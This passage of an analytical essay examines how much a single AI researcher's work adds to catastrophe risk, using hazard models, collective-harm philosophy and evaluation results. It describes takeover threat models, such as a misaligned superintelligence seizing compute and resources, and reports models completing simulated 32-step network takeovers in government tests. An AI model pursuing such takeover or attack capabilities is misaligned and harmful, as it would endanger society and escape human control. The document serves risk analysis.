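Michaelson suggests that in many places, shortages of land and water limit meat production more than a lack of profit does. Computing power may limit a lab's research in the same way. If researchers already propose more experiments than the lab can run, a new researcher's experiment displaces another. The new researcher's contribution is then the difference in value between the two, which could be small. An exception is a researcher who finds a way to train models with less computing power, since this lets the lab run more experiments.

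How much compute limits matter depends on how well research effort can stand in for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A value near zero means that one input can hardly replace the other, and a value above one means that it can do so fairly easily. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI-generated work and the human effort at the next stage. They use a standard formula, which can also combine research effort with compute:

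**progress = (½ × effort^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ**

The equal weights are an assumption, and so is applying 0.25 to compute, since Demirer and colleagues estimated that value for code. The table holds compute at 1 and varies research effort. Each figure is the extra progress from 1 percent more effort.

| Research effort, with compute at 1 | σ = 0.25 (poor substitutes) | σ = 2 (good substitutes) |
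|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.67% |

If researchers and compute are poor substitutes and a lab has far more researchers than its compute can support, one more adds almost nothing. If they are good substitutes, scarce compute barely reduces what the new researcher adds. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, a lab with too few researchers for its compute gets nearly the full benefit of another one.

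So scarce compute reduces how much one researcher matters, by an amount that depends on the balance between people and machines. A lab that doubles its compute moves from the third row of the table to the second, where the same researcher matters more than four times as much. A researcher who uses scarce compute as an excuse is assuming that the lab will stay short of it for as long as the work remains useful.

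### Duplicated work, replacement hires and fixed dates

Labs sometimes have two teams working on the same problem. Suppose each has a 60 percent chance of solving it, independently of the other. Together they have an 84 percent chance, so the second team adds 24 points, or 40 percent of what it would add alone. If the first team's chance were 95 percent, the second would add only 3 points. Duplication reliably makes up for the loss of one team only when the other is almost certain to succeed, and even then the second team may get the answer sooner.

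Replacement works similarly, but with a delay. Suppose a researcher leaves who would otherwise have stayed four more years. The lab takes six months to fill the post, and the successor works at half speed for another six. The lab loses nine months of work out of 48, so about 19 percent of the researcher's contribution is not replaced, even if the successor ends up just as good.

A lab replaces a researcher who leaves only if it has a fixed number of posts. If it hires everyone who meets its standard, the apparent successor would have joined anyway, and nobody replaces the person who left. A researcher may be able to find out which way their lab hires. A successor may also come from a rival lab or from safety research, which leaves a gap there instead.

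The frontier depends on which systems exist, including unreleased ones, so small gains in speed can matter even when the release date is fixed. The start date of a training run matters more than the release date. Suppose a lab begins a major run every 90 days and includes whatever methods are ready. Finishing a method one day earlier has a 1 in 90 chance of getting it into a run 90 days sooner, which is one day sooner on average. For someone who doesn't know the schedule, this is a hidden threshold of the kind Kagan described.

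However, researchers usually know the schedule. Someone whose method will be ready three weeks before the cut-off can be confident that a day's delay won't keep it out of the run. This is the closest thing to Richard's T-shirts inside a lab. But saved time can carry over, like the unsold chicken in McMullen and Halteman's grocery store. A saved day is lost only if the researcher spends it waiting instead of starting the next project sooner.

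### One departure compared with many

Inferring the effect of one action from the effect of many is less reliable for a lab than for supermarkets. A million extra chicken purchases barely change conditions at any one store, but a hundred departures from the same lab change conditions there. Colleagues with spare time can cover for the first few people who leave, but later departures are harder to cover.

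The compute formula gives a rough idea of the difference. For a lab with twice as much research effort as compute and a σ of 0.25, losing 1 percent of its effort slows progress by 0.11 percent. Losing half of it slows progress by about 17 percent, or 0.35 percent for each 1 percent lost. The first departures therefore matter about a third as much as the average one. This discount is much smaller than the factor of a thousand or more that would make a researcher's share negligible.

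Several discounts together can reduce the figure further. If duplication, replacement and limited compute each let half of a contribution through, and they act independently, an eighth remains. Reducing it to a thousandth would take about ten such discounts, or one that blocks almost all of the contribution.

A researcher can also check a very low estimate of their effect against the lab's hiring. If an ordinary researcher's work had almost no effect, hiring a hundred more would be close to a waste of money, and a lab that keeps hiring presumably expects otherwise. McMullen and Halteman make a similar argument about food companies, which would lose profit if their orders ignored what customers bought. The evidence is weaker for labs, because a lab may also hire people to keep them from its rivals or to be ready for compute it has not yet bought.

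## Risk that rises with every advance

If every advance in capability makes catastrophe a little more likely, any work that advances the frontier adds some risk, and the remaining question is how much. This differs from risk with thresholds or buffers, where a contribution may have no effect.

### From monthly danger to a probability

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines the hazard of catastrophe as the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard, written H, is this hazard added up over time. H is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a hazard of 5 percent a month for two years adds up to 1.2. The monthly hazards can't be added to get the total chance of catastrophe, because each one applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

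The way round this is to multiply the chances of getting through each month. When the hazard acts continuously, the chance of getting through all of it is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, so the probability of catastrophe is:

**P = 1 − e^(−H)**

A hazard of 5 percent a month for two years therefore gives a 70 percent probability of catastrophe. In Gan's example, 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability nearly equals the cumulative hazard when the hazard is small, but falls further below it as the hazard grows. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

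### The risk that is already there

Suppose that one contributor adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. This cuts the chance of getting through safely by about 1 percent of itself, so:

**added probability ≈ (1 − P) × added hazard**

Here P is the probability of catastrophe without the contribution. If P is 10 percent, the extra 0.01 adds about 0.9 percentage points. If P is 75 percent, it adds only 0.25 percentage points, because the catastrophe would happen anyway in three-quarters of possible futures.

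| Probability without the contribution | Cumulative hazard | Points added by an extra 0.01 of hazard | Points added if the whole hazard grows by 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

An extra 0.01 of hazard matters even if catastrophe is 95 percent likely whatever one does. It still adds 50,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe kills 100 million people. A pessimist who uses the third column to excuse that extra hazard also assumes that everyone else's work will stay dangerous. If other people's efforts brought the risk down to 10 percent, the same work would add eighteen times as much risk.

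The last column describes a contributor who makes all the existing danger slightly worse, for instance by making every system a little more capable. The hazard this adds grows with the total hazard, and it raises the probability of catastrophe most when that probability is about 63 percent. A moderately pessimistic estimate of the total risk therefore implies a larger added risk than an optimistic one.

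Someone who can't choose between 10 and 75 percent as the probability of catastrophe can use the average, 42.5 percent, to calculate the expected effect of added hazard, as long as that hazard is the same in both cases. An extra 0.01 of hazard then raises the expected probability by about 0.57 percentage points.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan separates two sources of hazard, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world. It accrues every month, since a system in use for longer has more chances to do harm. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It accrues with each unit of capability gained, however long that takes. If labs halve their pace, they double the time they are exposed to state hazard at each level, but step hazard stays the same.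 If they pause, only state hazard keeps accruing.

In his model of competing labs, Gan adds up the two over capability levels. Leaving out the safety knowledge that lowers both over time, the sum is:

**H = total over all levels of (state hazard at the level × months spent there + step hazard of reaching it)**

In an invented example, each unit of capability raises the state hazard by 0.0005 a month, and gaining a unit adds 0.002 in step hazard. For 20 months, a contributor's work keeps the frontier one unit ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The extra state hazard is 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01. If the frontier also ends up one unit higher, the extra step hazard is 0.002. Together they raise a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 1.1 percentage points.

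If other labs catch up after five months, the extra state hazard is only 0.0025. The extra step hazard is zero, because the others would have taken the same step themselves. The contribution then adds about 0.2 points. A contributor's effect on state hazard therefore depends on how long the lead lasts, while the effect on step hazard depends on whether the step would have happened without the contribution.

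The example assumes that the danger continues for a fixed time. Gan instead assumes that it ends once AI surpasses top human experts in every field, and counts hazard only until then. Under that assumption, a faster lab spends fewer months at each dangerous level, so speed would lower the total hazard if state hazard were the only danger and nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime.

Graded risk can also rise unevenly. Gan's scenario runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe that he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of this range. On the curve he fits, the first hundredth of the range adds about 0.004 to the cumulative hazard and the last hundredth adds about 0.034, an almost ninefold increase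 without a jump.

In this scenario, more capable models speed up research, so a lab's early work brings the dangerous stretch closer even if its own stretch is comparatively safe. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

### Disruptions that build up to a trigger

The catastrophe in Gan's models is a loss of control over AI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive, meaning that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or permanently cripples humanity. The single identifiable cause is a misaligned superintelligence that gains computing power, uses it to become more capable, and then gains control of more resources, while economic and government responses are too weak to stop it.

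Decisive risk can accumulate, even though it sounds like a pure threshold. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that each choice to build a slightly more advanced system adds to the total probability of extinction. She thinks this defeats the precautionary principle, which, roughly, forbids policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose a regulator forbids any step that adds at least 1 percentage point of risk, and labs take 100 steps that each add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. No step adds more than 0.995 points, so the rule permits them all, and the total probability of extinction reaches 63 percent. The rule would forbid the steps only if the regulator judged them together, and Vredenburgh sees nothing in the principle that requires this.

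Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, AI has polluted public debate with forgeries, governments and companies watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

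Each new advance adds to this total in stages. A stronger model makes some harmful act, such as forging a voice or breaking into a network, slightly easier. The damage spreads to whatever depends on the target and combines with damage from other AI systems. The institutions that respond then have less capacity for the next disruption. Even if the advance never causes a disaster directly, it leaves society less able to survive one.

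The account combines gradual build-up with a threshold, because it ends in a trigger. In a simple model, one serious shock strikes each year, and its size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Society's resilience is 95, and it collapses if a shock exceeds that, so each shock has a 5 percent chance of causing collapse. An advance that lowers resilience by 0.1 raises that chance to 5.1 percent, and the probability of collapse over ten years from 40.1 to 40.8 percent. Collapse is sudden, but the risk of it rises a little with each loss of resilience, because nobody knows how large the next shock will be.

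If resilience stood at 130 instead, no shock could cause a collapse, and lowering it by 0.1 would change nothing that year. The extra 30 points are a buffer like Richard's spare T-shirts, but his leftovers vanish every month, while lost resilience can carry over. If it does, 300 advances of the same size would bring resilience down to 100, where any further loss would be dangerous. The first of those advances would have contributed as much to the decline as the last.

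Vredenburgh compares this to banks, which ran down their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. Until reserves fell too low, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system still withstood shocks. This slack hid the damage from the people causing it, and nobody tightened the rules.

The argument fails if society repairs itself between disruptions. Kasirzadeh's own sketch includes partial recoveries within an overall decline, but a thought experiment can't show whether repairs would keep pace in practice. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That supports her claim that a local shock can reach everyone, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent.

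Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, puts more weight on how harms interact. He argues that AI could cause several kinds of harm that together could be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and could amount to a catastrophe. Suppose that disinformation and cyberattacks would each do 10 units of harm alone, and that their interaction adds a tenth of the product of the two. The total is 30. One more unit of disinformation now adds 2 units of harm, instead of the 1 it would add without cyberattacks. In this example, a lab that tested for each danger separately would miss half of the harm it adds.

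Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on cases where the harms outweigh the benefits, and sets aside the possibility that AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack. Some advances may make society more resilient and so reduce the risk. Neither he nor Kasirzadeh estimates how much the average advance adds to the risk.

### Losing influence without a trigger

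Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how risk can build up without a trigger. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. AI that replaces people weakens both the steering and the need for people, even if each AI system does what its users ask.

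If an advance in AI let a model do some task more cheaply than a person, firms that kept employing people for it would lose business to firms that didn't, so most would switch. Less of the economy's income would go to workers, who would then have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to produce what workers want. The government would collect less of its revenue from workers and have less need to keep them educated, productive and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and are less accountable to their citizens.

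People could try to use one system to protect themselves from another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this often just moves the problem from one to the other. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes the next advance harder to resist.

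Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. They think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction.

History gives some evidence against them. Workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to other work, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental tasks. A century of stable shares can't settle whether future systems will do that.

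Early advances might not look harmful. In one simplified model, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged each advance by its effect on wages would approve of all the early ones. In this account, the harm builds up with each advance, but the visible effects may look beneficial for years.

### Harms without a sharp point

Gradual disempowerment raises a problem that the threshold argument avoids. Nobody could name the advance at which humanity lost its influence, so a lab might say that its own advance made no difference to whether people were disempowered. The philosopher Julia Nefsky made this kind of objection in a 2011 reply to Kagan, and Nye explains it in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* using Derek Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers.

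In Parfit's case, each of 1,000 torturers presses a button that slightly increases an electric current running through 1,000 victims. The victims feel fine before any button is pressed and are in agony once all of them have been, yet no victim notices the difference that any one press makes.

Kagan claimed that some presses must make a difference even here. A victim asked how she feels after every press will say "fine" at the start and "terrible" at the end, so her answer must change at some press. Nefsky replied that the answers are unreliable. A victim might report feeling worse at the 21st press because she has just realised that she feels worse than at the beginning, even though the 21st press felt no worse than the 20th. There may also be no fact about whether the 21st press hurts more, just as there is no fact about which grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, a torturer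 could be certain that no victim is definitely worse off because of one press.

Nye accepts that the boundaries may be vague but denies that this excuses the torturers. His reply uses a standard treatment of vague words, supervaluationism, on which a statement is definitely true if it is true under every reasonable way of making the vague words precise. One way might put all the extra pain at ten particular presses, and another might spread it evenly over all 1,000. Under each of them, the steps add up to the full difference between feeling fine and being in agony. A torturer who doesn't know how many others have pressed has an equal chance of being at any step, so:

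**expected harm to one victim = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀₀) / 1,000 = full harm / 1,000**

Here h₁ is the harm that the first press adds, h₂ the harm that the second adds, and so on. With 1,000 victims, one press does the same expected harm as putting one person through the whole torture. Vagueness doesn't affect this result, which is the same however one draws the boundaries.

The argument depends on the torturers not knowing their position in the sequence. If one of them knew they were making the 21st press, some reasonable ways of drawing the boundaries would count that press as harmless, and Nye's principle would not settle the case.

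Other philosophers doubt that harms without sharp thresholds exist. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr agrees that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument, but argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell argues that people misdescribe these cases. In Chappell's view, either many contributions each do a very small amount of harm or a few trigger a large change, and the expected harm is about the same either way.

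### When the thing that rises is a probability

Most of the AI accounts concern the chance of a catastrophe. The torturers' excuse is tempting because a pain that nobody notices may not count as a worse pain, but a probability can matter without anyone noticing it. The harm at stake is also the whole catastrophe, however small the change in its likelihood. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Nefsky herself separates an extremely small chance of making a difference, as in voting, from a chance of making only a tiny difference. An AI advance that adds a little hazard falls into the first category.

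Some advances may add nothing to the probability of catastrophe, but the others must then add more, so a contributor who can't tell which are which should still expect their own advance to add the average amount.

Nefsky's objection can also apply earlier in the chain. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she considers the argument that a car journey does a little harm because it raises the sea slightly. She answers that a sea a trillionth of a metre higher may do no more damage. Similarly, a model that scores slightly higher on every test might be able to do exactly the same harmful things as the one before, so the hazard would not change. But models do eventually become able to do new things. If nobody knows which small improvement will make the next harmful act possible, each has some chance of doing so, as with the unknown thresholds.

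She also argues that if a climate threshold is crossed during one person's drive, other people's emissions would have crossed it a moment later anyway, so the drive mattered only if global emissions happened to peak at that point. She accepts a tiny chance of this. The AI case differs under state hazard, because a dangerous system that arrives a month earlier can add a month of danger. Her argument fits step hazard better, because a step that someone else would have taken a moment later adds no risk.

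Probabilities can be vague too, and there may be no fact about whether the evidence supports a risk of 12.31 or 12.32 percent. The philosopher Susanna Rinard proposed that an act is wrong if its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit under every reasonable set of probabilities, and Nye adapted his principle for vague harms from hers. If all reasonable estimates of the risk an advance adds lie between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points, then for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, the advance adds between 10,000 and 100,000 expected deaths. A benefit too small to justify 10,000 expected deaths could not justify the advance. If the reasonable estimates include zero, the principle doesn't settle whether the advance is wrong, and the contributor needs better evidence about what advances do.

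The original objection applies most directly to relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but gradually lose influence. The loss comes in degrees, like the pain the torturers inflict, and a lab usually knows roughly whether its advance comes early or late, which weakens Nye's reply. The loss could be described as a falling chance that people ever regain control, but "control" is vague too. A definition of catastrophe that counts deaths avoids this problem. A definition that also includes outcomes "comparably bad" to 100 million deaths, like the one in *Against racing to AGI*, requires a judgement about whether and when a rich but powerless humanity qualifies.

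## Do dangerous AI capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps?

How steeply risk rises at today's frontier depends partly on whether dangerous capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps. Broad measures of AI capability have climbed steadily for years, but some models have gone from always failing at a dangerous task to usually succeeding within months. The same underlying progress can produce both patterns.

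### Broad measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch calculates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Progress sped up in 2024, but no single model scored far above the trend.

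METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a human needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

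Growth has since sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of METR's November 2026 update. By that account, the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

METR warns against reading much into any one of these numbers. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human times could cut the 50 percent horizons of frontier models by about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 0 to 60 percent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added longer tasks, but in *AI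 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe the capabilities as getting harder to measure.

These caveats make it hard to say whether one model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of another, but they matter less for the overall trend, a rise from minutes to days.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The clearest case of an abrupt change comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

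AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compares two models that Anthropic produced within about two months of each other in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

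The improvement is about a third when measured in steps, but the capability seems to appear suddenly when measured in completed attacks. Mythos Preview barely stood out on single tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it solved over 85 percent of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as its rivals.

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes more than a third of the time.

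The network was also an easy target, since it had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

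GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 on Epoch's index, four points below GPT-6 Astra, or about three months of progress at 15 points a year. The index covers much more than hacking, so the gap in hacking ability may be larger. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, and a model between Sol and Astra might have succeeded some of the time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a router error shortened the attack by letting the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre accepted these limits but noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

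### Why steady gains can produce sudden success

Suppose that an attack has n steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened in the others. Then:

**chance of completing the attack = pⁿ**

A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps completes a 32-step attack about 3 percent of the time. If its score on a test of single steps rises eight points, to 98 percent, it completes the attack about 52 percent of the time.

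| Success at each step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.1% | 0% | 6% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% | 0% | 15% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 8% | 48% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 28% | 64% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 85% | 53% | 78% |

The same arithmetic connects METR's steady trend to AISI's sudden results. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its chance of completing a 20-hour task is 0.5^(20/h), where h is its time horizon in hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 2.5 hours to 20 hours in a year, and the chance of completing the task rises from 0.4 percent to 50 percent.

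The effect of a contributor's small improvement depends heavily on how capable frontier models already are. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 90.1 percent adds about 0.12 percentage points to the chance of completing a 32-step task. Raising it from 98 to 98.1 percent adds about 1.7 points, fourteen times as much. A contributor who does not know how long or difficult a dangerous task is has to average the effect over the possibilities, as with the unknown thresholds.

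Society faces many possible attacks of different lengths, so the total danger may rise more smoothly than the chance of any one attack, as it does with several thresholds. The average in the last column climbs fairly evenly because short attacks become feasible early and long ones late. The risk of a catastrophe that required one particular long attack would rise more steeply.

### Where the steps are not independent

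AISI's figures only roughly fit the simple formula, which assumes that a run ends at the first failure and that every step is equally hard. Under those assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that it succeeded at about 95.3 percent of steps and should have finished about 22 percent of its runs. It finished none of ten, which would happen by luck about 9 percent of the time. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies that it should have finished 46 percent of its runs, but it finished 30 percent. The samples are too small to prove anything, but both models finished fewer runs than the formula predicts, as one would expect if a few steps were much harder than the rest.

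An attack's success can depend mostly on one hard step. If a model succeeds at each of 31 steps 99.9 percent of the time and at the last one 30 percent of the time, it completes the attack 29 percent of the time, and further practice on the easy steps barely helps. Progress then looks gradual if the model slowly gets better at the hard step, and sudden if it learns the missing skill all at once. Zero Energy may be an example of sudden progress, because AISI saw the two successful models do original security research that it had not seen on any of its earlier networks.

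Models can also retry failed steps. If each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, a model with three tries per step completes 32 steps about 1 percent of the time. With five tries the rate is 36 percent, and with ten it is 97 percent. A larger budget of attempts can therefore have the same effect as a better model, as long as failures have no consequences. In a real network, each failure might alert a defender, so the jump would come later.

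In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the budget affects scores. They gave models up to a thousand times the usual number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already large limit added 0.3 points.

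Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and they did not consistently need fewer tokens. So a test with a small budget can miss a capability that a well-funded attacker could already use, and the capability will seem to arrive suddenly when someone pays for a longer run.

Errors can also build on one another. *CyScenarioBench*, a test from the AI security company Irregular, found that models often did well at single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or fix problems they had caused. Better recovery from mistakes would raise the chance of success at every later step at once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* names this ability, along with greater reliability, as a main reason time horizons have grown.

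### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated a similar pattern in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper lists many tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and models above some size did much better. Extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted the improvement.

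Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Many tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time scores 3 percent on such a test, while one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time scores 59 percent. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

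Later work found that scoring does not explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction reached a certain level, and then they improved, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

Whether the jump disappears under partial-credit scoring matters less for catastrophe risk. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may have achieved nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring can be the right way to measure harm. Partial credit still gives useful warning because it shows progress before any attack succeeds. But AISI had such measurements and expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026, which is some evidence that people can't yet turn these warnings into reliable forecasts.

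### A biology trial that found no clear uplift

Better test scores do not always lead to a dangerous outcome. AISI reports that frontier models far outperform PhD-level experts, who scored 38 percent, on its biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is not as useful as a PhD researcher's help in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested that kind of help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that together resembled the stages of producing a virus from genetic material. Roughly four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with roughly five in the internet group (nearly 7 percent).

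The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one.

If AI had raised success by that much at every step, far more participants should have completed the whole sequence. For example, three steps at 40 percent each give a 6 percent chance of completing all three, while three steps at 56 percent give 18 percent. The trial found no such increase, so AI may have helped less than the estimate suggests, or helped little at the stages where novices usually got stuck. Newer models could do better than the mid-2025 models tested. The result casts doubt on whether a model becomes proportionally more dangerous as it gets better at answering biology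 questions. It fits either a gradual rise that was still too small to detect or a threshold that those models had not reached.

### Levels in company frameworks

Companies set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

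Applying the definition takes judgement, because nobody can say exactly how many systems count as "many" or how hardened a target must be. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it tightened its controls before finishing its tests. Within a few weeks, it had completed more tests and decided to treat Astra as its first Critical model, so the label changed while the model's abilities stayed much the same.

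Anthropic's equivalents for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. Roughly, CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could help better-resourced groups develop new ones that might be far worse. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but that, without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore add danger without reaching the CB-2 threshold.

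These levels work like a legal blood alcohol limit. A driver just over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the police need a number. A company needs some point at which it must add safeguards, but its choice isn't evidence that danger jumps there. So a lab can't cite a rating of High rather than Critical as evidence that its model adds negligible risk.

Companies' capability thresholds can also cause sudden drops in danger. If a company restricts access or adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, its released systems may become less dangerous even though the underlying capability has risen. OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, so what the public could do with the model changed less than AISI's tests with safeguards switched off would suggest.

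### Chain reactions and automated research

The strongest argument for a true threshold concerns AI that improves AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each one leads to is called k. A small change in the reactor can raise k from 0.99, where a reaction started from outside dies away, to 1.01, where it grows until something stops it.

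Something similar could happen in AI research. Suppose that human researchers produce h months of progress in a given period, and that each month of progress makes AI systems good enough to add k further months. Then:

**total progress = h / (1 − k)**

With k at 0.5, progress is twice as fast as humans alone could make it. At 0.9 it is ten times as fast, and at 0.95 twenty times. When k reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a steady speed, because AI keeps accelerating its own development without more human effort. In this account, the danger threshold is the point where k passes 1, which could happen through gradual improvements.

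In September 2026, the public evidence showed no such sustained loop. Epoch's index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, without speeding up again. Technology writer Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* also found no acceleration in OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks.

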